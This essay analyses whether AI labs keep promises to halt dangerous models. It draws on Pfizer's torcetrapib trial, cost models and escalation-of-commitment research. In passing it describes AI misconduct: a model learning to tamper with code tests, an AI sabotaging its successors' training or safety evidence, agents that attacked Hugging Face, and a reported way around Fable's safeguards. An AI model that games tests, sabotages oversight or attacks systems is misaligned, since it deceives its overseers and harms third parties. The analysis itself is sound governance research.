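Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol, which doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks. Pfizer tested it in ILLUMINATE, a Phase III trial of 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), about half of them took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and the rest took Lipitor with a placebo. The trial was supposed to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but it ended after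 a median follow-up of 550 days.

Pfizer had hired a board of independent scientists to monitor the trial, as drug companies usually do. Every month the board compared deaths and illnesses in the two groups, and nobody at Pfizer was allowed to see the figures. According to Berenson's *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (2006), the board called on the evening of Friday 1 December 2006 to recommend stopping the trial. By then 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer's chief scientist heard at seven the next morning, and the company's leaders were discussing the recommendation on a conference call by eight. They decided to stop the trial less than three hours later, and that night Pfizer announced it had abandoned the drug.

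Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on torcetrapib, according to Berenson, or $800 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer Ends Clinical Trials for the CETP,Torcetrapib (Illuminate) Due to Safety Concerns* (2006). Two days before the company decided to stop, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had told investors that the drug could be one of the most important developments in heart disease for decades. Both the money spent and Kindler's public commitment should have made stopping harder.

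Pfizer had many other projects but no replacement ready. When it announced the decision, Pfizer (2006) called its experimental drugs "the largest pipeline in its history", and the Sun Journal reported that it had 242 research programmes. Yet Berenson described its pipeline of drugs close to market as nearly empty. These descriptions could both be true, because most of the 242 programmes were years from producing anything. The programmes were also largely independent projects. Pfizer had two other drugs that raised good cholesterol and could have served as substitutes, but both were at a very early stage.

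Pfizer had meant torcetrapib to take over from Lipitor, which was still earning about $13 billion a year. Lipitor would have kept earning that with or without torcetrapib until its patent expired, perhaps as early as 2010. On the first trading day after torcetrapib failed, Pfizer's shares fell by 11 percent, reducing its market value by $21 billion, according to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*. Investors evidently did not expect Pfizer's other programmes to fill the gap.

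### What an outside decision-maker can do

Pfizer stopped a very valuable project within a day, without a substitute, but this is weak evidence that an AI lab with a good outside monitor doesn't need a substitute. By the time Pfizer's executives met, the drug was no longer worth much. The FDA was very unlikely to approve a heart medicine that increased deaths, and selling it would have invited lawsuits like those Merck faced over Vioxx, a painkiller it had withdrawn. Most of the $21 billion was lost because of what the monitoring board had found, and Pfizer could not have saved it by carrying on. A dangerous AI model, however, can still be worth a great deal to a lab that ignores the warning.

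The board got the finding to Pfizer early and in a form that was hard to dispute. If executives had watched the deaths accumulate month by month, they might have found reasons to wait, much as the students in Arkes and Blumer's experiments became more hopeful about projects they had invested in. Even the head of the scientific committee that ran the trial said he had believed it was going as expected. In Guedj and Scharfstein's terms, the board's members had no private benefit from continuing.

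The board could only recommend that Pfizer stop. Pfizer had reason to comply because it would otherwise have had to explain to the FDA, and possibly to a court, why it kept giving patients a drug that its own monitors considered deadly. In the condition L − qR ≤ P, such an outside finding raises P, the cost of breaking the promise, so it can make up for a missing substitute. The invented lab, with L at $4 billion and P at $2 billion, would halt without any substitute if an outside finding raised P to $4 billion. If it had a secure substitute worth $1 billion, raising P to $3 billion would be enough.

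Merely involving an outsider does not make a company more likely to stop a weak drug. Of the young companies' candidates in Guedj and Scharfstein's study, 62.5 percent belonged to alliances, in which a large drug company typically paid for trials in exchange for the right to sell the drug. Candidates with such partners advanced at about the same rate as those without. Unlike a monitoring board, the partner hoped to profit from the drug and did not have sole access to the results.

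ILLUMINATE's monitors also had an unusually clear question to answer, because they could compare deaths in two groups of about 7,500 people each that differed only in whether they took the drug. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues later reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007) that the risk of death was 58 percent higher with torcetrapib. Outside evaluators of AI models have no such comparison for most of the dangers that would trigger a halt, so a lab has more room to argue with them.

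A company can have both an outside monitor to judge whether a drug will work and another project to turn to if it won't. In December 2025 BioWorld reported that Arcus Biosciences and its partner Gilead were ending Phase III work on a cancer drug, domvanalimab, after an independent monitoring committee said it would fail in stomach and oesophageal cancers. Arcus moved its effort to a drug for kidney cancer.

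Pfizer could not rely on its two early cholesterol drugs in the same way. They were the projects best suited to replace torcetrapib, but its failure had put them in doubt too. Scientists did not yet know whether torcetrapib had harmed patients through a defect of its own, such as its tendency to raise blood pressure, or whether raising good cholesterol in this way was itself dangerous. An FDA official said that the failure did not rule out similar drugs but should make everyone cautious.

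## Safety triggers that stop the substitutes too

Torcetrapib's failure cast doubt on Pfizer's two other cholesterol drugs because they were meant to work in the same way. An AI lab's models usually have even more in common. In the condition for a halt, L − qR ≤ P, the chance that a substitute will be allowed to continue (q) depends largely on whether the other models share the problem that stopped the first.

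### What a lab's models have in common

Labs often sell one trained model as several products. Anthropic offers Claude Fable to everyone and Claude Mythos to vetted organisations, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but a fault in the underlying model would affect both products.

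Models that a lab trains separately may still share methods and data. Suppose a lab rewards its models for writing code that passes automatic tests, and its largest model learns to tamper with the tests. The phone model may have learned to do the same if the lab trained it with the same rewards. Labs use this kind of resemblance as evidence that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's current models were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (goals or habits its developers did not intend), partly because of its experience with earlier models. By the same reasoning, bad behaviour in earlier models is evidence that later ones may behave badly too.

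A lab's models also help build one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the risk that an AI system used inside an AI company could manipulate the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety. A lab that caught a model doing this would have to recheck every other model that model had worked on.

A lab's projects also share security and staff. A hacker who can reach one set of weights can probably reach others on the same network. The specialists who were going to test the phone model may be needed to investigate a halted model, so the phone model could wait months even if nothing is wrong with it.

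The table shows which substitutes would probably continue under each of four kinds of trigger. It is partly inference, because Anthropic's policies do not list which projects would continue during a halt.

| Trigger | Older model | Smaller model | Specialised product | Next large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can help with biological weapons | Survives if below the threshold | Survives if below the threshold | Survives if it cannot give such help, or perhaps if only vetted customers can use it | Training can continue, but release waits for safeguards |
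| Weights are too easy to steal | Survives if less capable | Survives if less capable | Stops if it runs on the halted model | Stops once it matches the halted model |
| Misaligned behaviour comes from a shared training method | Survives if it predates the method | Probably stops if it shares the method | Probably stops if it shares the method | Stops until the lab fixes the method |
| Models can automate AI research | Survives for customers | Survives for customers | A weather model survives, but a coding assistant may not | Stops |

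### A model that can help with weapons

A threshold for help with biological weapons applies to one model at a time, so it leaves the most room for substitutes. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, if a model reached the threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would try stopgaps, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model for the dangerous subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and "replace it with a model that falls below the Capability Threshold", so the planned substitute was an older model.

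Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a similar switch in June 2026. When Fable's safeguards block a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A lab that can reliably switch models this way may not need to halt the release at all.

The next large model could also stay in training. Version 2.2 allowed training to continue if the weights were secure, even if the filters for users were unfinished. The new model would still need working filters before release, so it could use the idle chips but could not quickly replace the lost sales.

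Older models become less useful as substitutes once several generations have crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the new model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so if someone found a reliable way around them, Anthropic could not solve the problem by going back to Fable 5.

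The substitute would need a model from below the threshold, which might be quite old. Anthropic first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so by December 2026 its most capable models from before the switch were more than a year and a half old. Epoch AI found that small open models catch up with the frontier in less than a year, which suggests that customers could by then run something as good on their own computers. The substitute would be allowed to continue, but R would be small.

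An older model can also cross a threshold after its release, because people find better ways to use it. In version 2.2, Anthropic planned to consider retesting existing models as well as new ones, and treated six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning as a reason for a full assessment. Small models could eventually cross the threshold too, since it depends on what a model can do, and small models keep improving.

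A lab may be able to keep selling a specialised product after a safety trigger if it can control who uses it. Version 2.2 allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave the same level of assurance. A lab might therefore keep selling a model to biology laboratories while withholding it from the public.

However, a government may not make that distinction. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The newsletter *AI #173* identifies them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and traces the order to a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The order stopped the specialised product along with the general one. It did not cover Opus 4.8, although the newsletter says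 that model could easily find the same software flaws. The order came from a government and was not a trigger in the lab's own policy, but it shows that a substitute's survival can depend on the wording of the halt as well as on the substitute's capabilities.

### Weights that are too easy to steal

Poor security is a problem for every model that would be dangerous if stolen. Version 2.2 therefore said that if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would not train any other model with "comparable or greater capabilities" until that security was in place. It would compare models by effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

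Suppose the halted model has an effective compute of 100, last year's model has 40 and the phone model has 15. The lab can keep selling last year's model and training the phone model. If the next large model is meant to reach 400, the lab can start training it but has to pause at about 100, a quarter of the way through. The lab then has to find other work for the chips, and it cannot use them for any model as capable as the halted one.

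Products built on the halted model are more at risk. If no stopgap, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights. A specialised product running on them would then stop working unless the lab could move it to an older model.

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 followed a similar pattern. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Rojas reports that Anthropic's existing models stayed available. But Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted the delay. After a break-in, a lab would have to find out what the hackers had taken or changed, and until then it might not be able to vouch for its older models.

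### Misaligned behaviour from a shared method

If a training method causes misaligned behaviour, whether a model has to stop depends more on how it was trained than on its size. Suppose a lab adopts a faulty method in April. A large model finished in March can continue, but a phone model trained in June may have to stop. The lab might argue that the phone model is too weak to do much harm even if it shows the same misaligned behaviour. That would be a reasonable argument for continuing under supervision only if the lab had tested what the phone model could do.

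Whether a safety trigger covers a model also depends on how people use it. Anthropic's current threshold for misalignment covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deception and independent action. A phone model that suggests recipes would probably fall outside this threshold, but it could fall inside if the lab gave it access to its own training code.

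A lab may have to decide whether to halt before it knows which models are affected. To find out, investigators must identify the cause, which could lie in the data, the rewards or something specific to one model. Until they know, a cautious lab would stop every model with a similar history, including most of its substitutes. A lab keen to keep selling would be tempted to assume that the fault was confined to one model.

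Evidence about one set of models has already made a lab less confident that another set is safe. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It released the new models anyway, so this case is not evidence that a halt on one model would extend to others.

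OpenAI went further in response to its own incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company strengthened its safeguards in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face and because there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the development and release of new models. OpenAI has also said that it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

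The capability finding was about one model, Astra, but the pause covered several. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, calls Astra the first model the company had designated as critical. A pause in evaluation particularly affects substitutes, because an untested model is not ready to replace the halted one. But OpenAI was responding to both problems at once, so its decision does not show how widely it would have paused for either alone.

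### Models that can automate AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research used to apply to a single model and now applies to the whole company. In version 2.2, a model crossed the lower of two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Version 3.4 instead covers all the company's models together, or its overall pace of progress.

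Anthropic's November 2026 finding was company-wide in this sense. Zinner points out that the company's stock-market filing does not name the future models on which the finding depends. Halting any one model would therefore not have undone it. The promises in Appendix A to delay "AI development and deployment" as needed are equally broad.

A lab that halted for this reason would have to delay its next large model, but it could probably keep selling older models to people who write emails or study proteins, because the main danger comes from AI speeding up the lab's own research. A coding assistant is a doubtful substitute because it does much of the work that the lab is trying to slow down. Many copies of a small model might do that work too.

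Moving chips and researchers to other AI projects would be an even bigger problem. For most triggers, experiments on later models are a good use of idle chips, but here they could continue the acceleration that caused the halt. The lab could safely move people to security work or weather forecasting, but it would recover less money that way.

Later models can face extra requirements when a model comes close to this threshold. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, it found it hard to rule out the research threshold in version 2.2, and it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Writing a report is a much smaller burden than halting, but if a similar rule required a halt, the lab could not use its next large model as a substitute.

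### How the halt fails as q falls

For the invented lab, L = 4, R = 2.5 and P = 2, in billions of dollars. Nobody has measured q for a real lab, so the values in the next table are invented too. Their ranking reflects how widely each trigger is likely to apply.

| Trigger | q | Expected cost of halting, in billions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 0.9 | 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 | Halts |
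| Weights too easy to steal | 0.85 | 4 − 2.125 = 1.875 | Halts |
| Automated AI research | 0.6 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | Breaks the promise |
| Shared training method | 0.5 | 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 | Breaks the promise |

The same lab, with the same substitute, will halt as promised for some dangers but not for others. An outsider who saw it halt over biological weapons would be wrong to expect it to halt after discovering misaligned behaviour.

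More substitutes help only if they can fail separately. Suppose the lab has three substitutes, each with an even chance of surviving. Any one of them could recover the full $2.5 billion, but the lab has the chips and customers for only one. If they survive or fail independently, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The expected cost of halting is then about $1.81 billion, so the lab halts. If all three share the same suspect training method and must stop together, the probability that any survive is still 0.5, and the lab breaks its promise to halt.

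### What a lab would have to keep separate

The cheapest precaution is to keep an older model ready for sale. The lab has already paid to train it, and may have done so before adopting a faulty method. The lab would still have to maintain the model, retest it as people find new ways to use it, and reserve enough chips to serve customers who suddenly need it. The lab would also have to avoid updating the model with the newest training methods, even when they would improve it.

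Keeping a new model separate costs more. The lab would need to train its phone model with different data and rewards, and without using the large model's answers, which might pass on that model's faults. It would lose some of the savings from developing one method for everything, and the phone model would probably be worse. A separate testing team would let work on the phone model continue during an investigation, but people with the right skills are scarce.

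Separate security requires staff and makes work less convenient. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Its 2024 plans included several levels of clearance and limits on who could see its training techniques. Barriers like these can stop one break-in from exposing everything, but they also make it harder for researchers to use ideas from other teams.

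A lab might instead watch its substitutes more closely. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If $1 billion of the invented lab's R comes from idle chips and monitoring takes up a fifth of them, R falls from 2.5 to 2.3, and the lab needs q to be at least 0.87 instead of 0.8. The monitoring helps only if it improves the substitute's chance of survival enough to offset the fall in R.

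Separation can pass that test and still be a poor investment for the lab. Suppose a different training method makes the phone model less valuable, so that R falls to 2.2, but raises q from 0.5 to 0.95. Halting now has an expected cost of 4 − 2.09 = $1.91 billion, less than the $2 billion cost of breaking the promise, so the lab keeps its promise. But it saves only $90 million each time such a trigger fires. If keeping the methods separate costs $100 million a year, the lab loses money even with one trigger every year. The people protected by the halt gain much more, but the lab has little financial reason to keep its methods separate unless they can make it do so.

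## How the expected cost of a halt affects the decision to declare one

A lab that would lose too much by halting can avoid a halt without breaking its promise if its staff find that the trigger has not fired. The tests are often ambiguous enough to allow this, and the people who interpret them know how much their employer would lose from a positive finding. Without lying, a team that reads each borderline result a little generously can reach the conclusion the company needs.

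### Pressure on Anthropic's assessors

The most direct evidence of this pressure comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise if-then commitments and later tried to make one work at Anthropic. He joined the company full-time in January 2025, with its Responsible Scaling Policy as his main job, and within weeks he was pushing to replace it. He explained his reasons in a personal post when Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

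Karnofsky's main worry was the next set of thresholds, which covered more serious help with weapons and dramatically faster AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its weights against state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

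A finding that a model had crossed either line could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and Karnofsky saw little public benefit to offset the damage. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, or that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

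This is one insider's recollection, and it includes no example of a particular assessment. Karnofsky led the work on the new policy, so he had reason to stress the faults of the old one, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But the pressure is awkward for an employee to admit, which makes his account of it more believable. That account is better evidence than his assurance that nobody gave in, because people under such pressure find it hard to notice how it affects their judgement.

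The threat of a halt had worked better at the previous level. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with weapons. That took cooperation from engineers who ran the products, staff who dealt with wrongly blocked customers, and partners who sold the models on other platforms. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed it without something very much like the policy. The target was ambitious but achievable. At the next level, staff could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The prospect of an expensive halt seems to push a lab to build safeguards if it can finish them in time, and otherwise to doubt the danger.

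### The grey zone

Karnofsky says a lab is in a "grey zone" when it can make neither a good case that the risk is low nor a compelling case that it is high. Anthropic entered the grey zone in May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In 2023 Karnofsky imagined that models would cross a recognisable line, early enough for labs to avoid serious danger but late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks that was a mistake, and expects labs to spend a long time in the grey zone.

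Karnofsky argues against promising to pause alone largely because a lab that must stop whenever it cannot show that the risk is low will stop when it cannot convince anyone else of the danger. He expects that outsiders would accuse it of crying wolf, while rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. The lab would also lose influence, because a proposal to slow down is more persuasive when it comes from the leading company. He accepts that pausing alone could sometimes be right, but that would depend on the politics of the moment and on who would believe the evidence, and he has very little confidence that anyone could write down the right circumstances in advance.

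This argument is stronger against pausing as a signal than against pausing as a precaution. A model that may help people make weapons does less harm if the lab doesn't release it, whether or not governments believe the warning. Karnofsky would have to answer that a rival would soon release something just as dangerous, and how soon depends on the lab's lead.

When results are ambiguous, the decision also depends on who has the burden of proof. The lab halts if it must show that the model is safe, but not if someone else must show that the model is dangerous. Since 2024 Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold, so on paper doubt counted against the model. But the people who decided whether that case was good enough were themselves under pressure.

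### The dispute over dropping the promise

Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. But they say that if the company had kept its promise to pause and then invoked the escape clause about competitors, it would have had a new incentive to argue that its own model added little to the risk others were already creating. This is partly why they prefer that Anthropic changed the policy openly.

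Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change, though, and some of their concerns remain. Other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked it to add some inexpensive firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

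Zvi Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he agrees that an open change is better than a silent breach. He treats the change as a broken promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that many staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be.

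Mowshowitz thinks that public anger over broken commitments enforced the old policy, and that Karnofsky has treated this anger as another reason to avoid commitments. This leaves "no commitments, only statements of intent". Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic, without the threat of having to stop, will invest too little in precautions. Karnofsky, who is more hopeful, thinks the old policy worked mainly because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal. He also thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still push people to meet the new goals.

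Mowshowitz also quotes a different worry from Chris Painter of METR, that without a threshold that can halt development, danger may rise too gradually for any single moment to cause alarm.

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, under a policy that no longer makes a halt automatic when the threshold is met. This gave Karnofsky's side some support, because it is what we would expect if people judge more candidly when less depends on the answer. But the models had also become more capable since February, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to be frank with investors.

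Whether Anthropic must halt now depends on questions about its lead and its competitors' safeguards, so any pressure to reach a convenient answer has probably shifted to those questions.

### What a substitute would change

Karnofsky relieved the pressure on a lab to avoid finding that a safety trigger had been met by removing the halt that would follow. A substitute project could relieve some of that pressure while keeping the halt, because the lab would lose less by halting.

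The effect is weaker than it was for keeping a promise once the trigger has fired. The invented lab from earlier sections loses 4 by halting, or 1.5 if it has a secure substitute, and 2 by openly breaking its promise, in billions of dollars. Suppose its testers have ambiguous results, and the lab can declare that the trigger has not fired. Call the chance that outsiders will later prove this wrong e, and suppose that the lab then pays the same penalty, P, as for an open breach. It declares the trigger and halts only if

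**L − qR ≤ eP**

| Chance of exposure (e) | Expected cost of a false all-clear | Without a substitute (halting costs 4) | With a secure substitute (halting costs 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | Gives the all-clear | Gives the all-clear |
| 80% | 1.6 | Gives the all-clear | Declares the trigger and halts |

A substitute that recovers 2.5 is enough to make the lab honour a halt, but at a 25 percent chance of exposure it would have to recover 3.5 to make the lab declare one. Likely exposure is not enough by itself either, because a lab without a substitute would still rather risk an expected loss of 1.6 than lose 4 by halting. This lab needs both a substitute and a high chance of exposure before it will declare a halt.

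Real assessors do not do this calculation, and the example leaves out harm that the lab's leaders would want to prevent even if nobody could blame them. Leaders who care strongly about that harm would declare the trigger at a lower chance of exposure. But in the grey zone, they can also tell themselves that the harm will probably never happen.

A substitute could make a dangerous finding much easier to report when only one model is at stake. If a new model lacks adequate filters for biology and the lab can sell last year's model for the two months it takes to build them, the testers know that a positive finding will lose the lab some sales and annoy some colleagues, rather than possibly ruin the company.

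Karnofsky described the second kind of pressure. The pause he feared would have covered every new model of comparable ability and might have lasted for years, while customers left for rivals with better products. Suppose this pause would cost the lab in the example 40, and sales of older models would recover 5 before the customers left. Halting would still cost the lab 35, far more than any of the penalties would, even if exposure were certain.

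Substitutes may also weaken the pressure to build safeguards quickly. Anthropic built its filters quickly partly because the policy made releasing new models depend on them. A lab that can do well with last year's model has less reason to hurry. For the public, slower work on safeguards is a smaller problem than a model wrongly declared safe, provided that the dangerous model stays unreleased in the meantime.

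### Stopping rules

Another remedy is to give managers less room for interpretation without changing the cost of halting. In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to stop people from pouring money into losing projects. They found that setting a minimum target in advance helped, and so did holding people accountable for how they made a decision rather than for how it turned out. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce the second finding in 2021, although they copied the original experiment as closely as they could.

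In experiments reported in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. The researchers tested five decision aids. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking the executives to write their own stopping rules at launch. A rule that somebody else had fixed beforehand, or a new decision-maker, worked best, but nothing removed the bias completely. AI labs have mostly relied on rules they wrote for themselves, the kind that helped little in the experiments. A threshold set in law, or one that a board imposed on its executives, would be closer to the kind that worked best.

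Even a rule set from outside can make people more likely to continue a project that narrowly fails it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 business students the case of a company that makes car valves. Its new product had about 25.25 percent of the market after one year and 23.75 percent after two. Half of the students had read that the share must be at least 25 percent, a rule the product now failed. Of these students, 72.6 percent chose to continue, compared with 50.8 percent of those given no rule. The difference was larger among students who took over a product someone else had launched, at 68.8 percent against 35.5 percent.

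In a second experiment, the instructions stated that the company should end the project if its share fell below 10 percent, and the share was 9.5 percent. Among students who had taken over the product, 56 percent of those given the rule continued the project, compared with 25 percent of those not given it.

Liang's explanation is that a near miss makes the minimum look within reach. People without a rule compare the result with the company's original, more ambitious forecast, and it looks bad. A safety standard could have the same effect. If a lab's filters must stop 99 percent of attacks but stop only 98 percent, managers may see a model that is almost ready and release it while engineers work on the last percentage point. Nobody made the students follow the rule, so the experiment is mainly a warning about rules that product managers apply to themselves.

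People in these experiments also had a clear figure, such as a market share, while an AI lab in the grey zone has nothing so definite. Karnofsky objects that people had to write firm rules years ahead, before they knew what the evidence would look like. A lab could reduce this problem by writing a rule for one training run shortly before it begins, naming the tests, the scores that would trigger a halt and what would stop. It would have to predict only a few months ahead, and it would not yet know which test results it wanted.

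### A decision-maker who did not start the project

In Liang's first experiment, giving the decision to someone new helped considerably when there was no stopping rule. Of the students who had launched the product themselves, 66.7 percent continued it, compared with 35.5 percent of those who inherited it. But the new decision-makers in such experiments have usually had no reason to hope the product would succeed.

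Managers' early optimism about a project may matter more than whether they made the decision to start it. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) separated the two effects by varying how involved managers were in a product's launch and how promising the product looked at the start. Managers continued with failing products mainly because they stayed optimistic after bad news arrived, even when they had not made the launch decision. An AI lab therefore might gain little by moving the decision to halt from the head of training to a chief executive who has spent a year telling investors how good the model will be.

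Dunegan and colleagues' study of engineering-company employees shows when a change of manager helped. Some employees read that they had approved the original spending on a doubtful customer, while others read that a predecessor had approved it. Half of each group also read that the decision had shown good judgement, and the other half read that it had shown poor judgement and could be seen as a disaster. The table shows how many then risked the remaining $40,000.

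| Who approved the spending | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 | 9 of 29 |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 | 15 of 30 |

Replacing the manager reduced escalation only where the original manager had received praise. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a company could keep its original managers if it was blunt with them about disappointing results. But the two versions also worded the options differently, one as saving $40,000 and the other as accepting a loss of $60,000, so the praise may not have caused the difference.

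If it was, the result is discouraging for AI labs. A team whose model crosses a dangerous capability threshold has usually built something impressive, and its members will be getting praise for it. They most resemble the employees in the top-left cell, who were the most determined to continue. The case for having someone else decide whether to declare a halt is therefore stronger at a lab than at a company whose product is failing.

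A lab could also present the project from the start as a real option, in which the first investment buys the chance to decide later whether to continue. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found that people who had assessed a project in this form took later bad news more seriously and escalated less, so keeping them was better than replacing them. A lab's managers could tell their board that a training run buys an option to release a model, and name the safety tests that will determine whether the lab uses it. This would cost almost nothing to try, though nobody has shown that it works when the bad news is about danger and the commercial news is good.

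### What outside evaluators can do

Outsiders can make a false all-clear riskier by raising the chance that it is exposed. The board that monitored torcetrapib had a stronger role, because it saw the deaths before Pfizer did. No AI lab had given an outsider a comparable role when Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, an independent reviewer had to examine a risk report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. The policy also provided for a yearly outside check of whether the company had followed its own procedures.

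Karnofsky gave reasons for starting so cautiously. A reviewer would see secret information and could criticise Anthropic in public, and the company would struggle to answer without revealing the secrets. Few organisations were both expert and independent, partly because many Anthropic employees had friends in the AI safety community and might become large donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work. Anthropic still aimed to begin regular reviews before its policy required them. Williams and Freund thought it could do more to create suitable reviewers, for instance by committing to work with them.

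Outside reviewers had a larger role by December 2026. Anthropic had found that it met the research threshold, and this finding meant it had to submit its risk reports to outside review. The company announced the finding five days after METR had raised the same possibility in its review. The timing does not prove that METR changed anyone's mind, but assessors have more reason to be careful when they know that an expert will publish a second opinion.

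The White House accord is due to bring in external auditors, but neither it nor Anthropic's policy lets a reviewer or auditor order a halt. Governments can order one for some models, as the US Commerce Department showed with its order to Anthropic in June.

An evaluator could be given the power to decide whether the trigger has fired, which is more than publishing an opinion but less than ordering a halt. The lab would still choose whether to keep its promise, but it could no longer avoid that choice by deciding for itself that the trigger hadn't fired. The invented lab's condition for halting would again be L − qR ≤ P, and a secure substitute worth 2.5 would again be enough to make it halt.

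The evaluator would face the same ambiguous evidence as the lab's own staff, so the rules would have to state which way to decide when the evidence is unclear. The evaluator would also need an income that did not depend on its finding, because an auditor that the lab chooses, pays and can replace next year has an incentive to find that the trigger has not fired.

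## Model releases that were withheld, delayed or withdrawn

The eight cases below, from 2019 to 2026, are the best-known in which a lab withheld or withdrew a model for safety reasons. They offer a rough check on whether labs halt more readily when they have something else to sell. They are much weaker evidence of whether labs keep written promises because, as far as outsiders know, no lab's own trigger required any of these halts. In six cases the lab acted at its own discretion, and in the other two the US government intervened.

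### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held a model back from its staff for such a review. In testing, the model found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out, without human help, how to exploit them. That skill is equally useful for attacking software and for repairing it. On 7 April Anthropic announced in the model's system card, a public report on its abilities and risks, that it would not offer the model to the public.

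The UK government's AI Security Institute partly confirmed the danger. It found Mythos Preview more capable at cyberattacks than earlier frontier models, though not beyond human performance, according to ITPro.

Anthropic's written policy would have allowed the release. In a footnote to the system card, the company wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Under version 3.0 of that policy, it had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged that catastrophic risk remained low. The policy had no trigger for cyberattacks, the danger that led Anthropic to stop the release.

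The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed its risk analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed the deadline for publishing it. If so, Anthropic failed to meet this requirement even though it was more cautious about the release than its policy required.

The halt was also partial. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that could use the model to find weaknesses in their software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also had access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's own staff kept using the model throughout.

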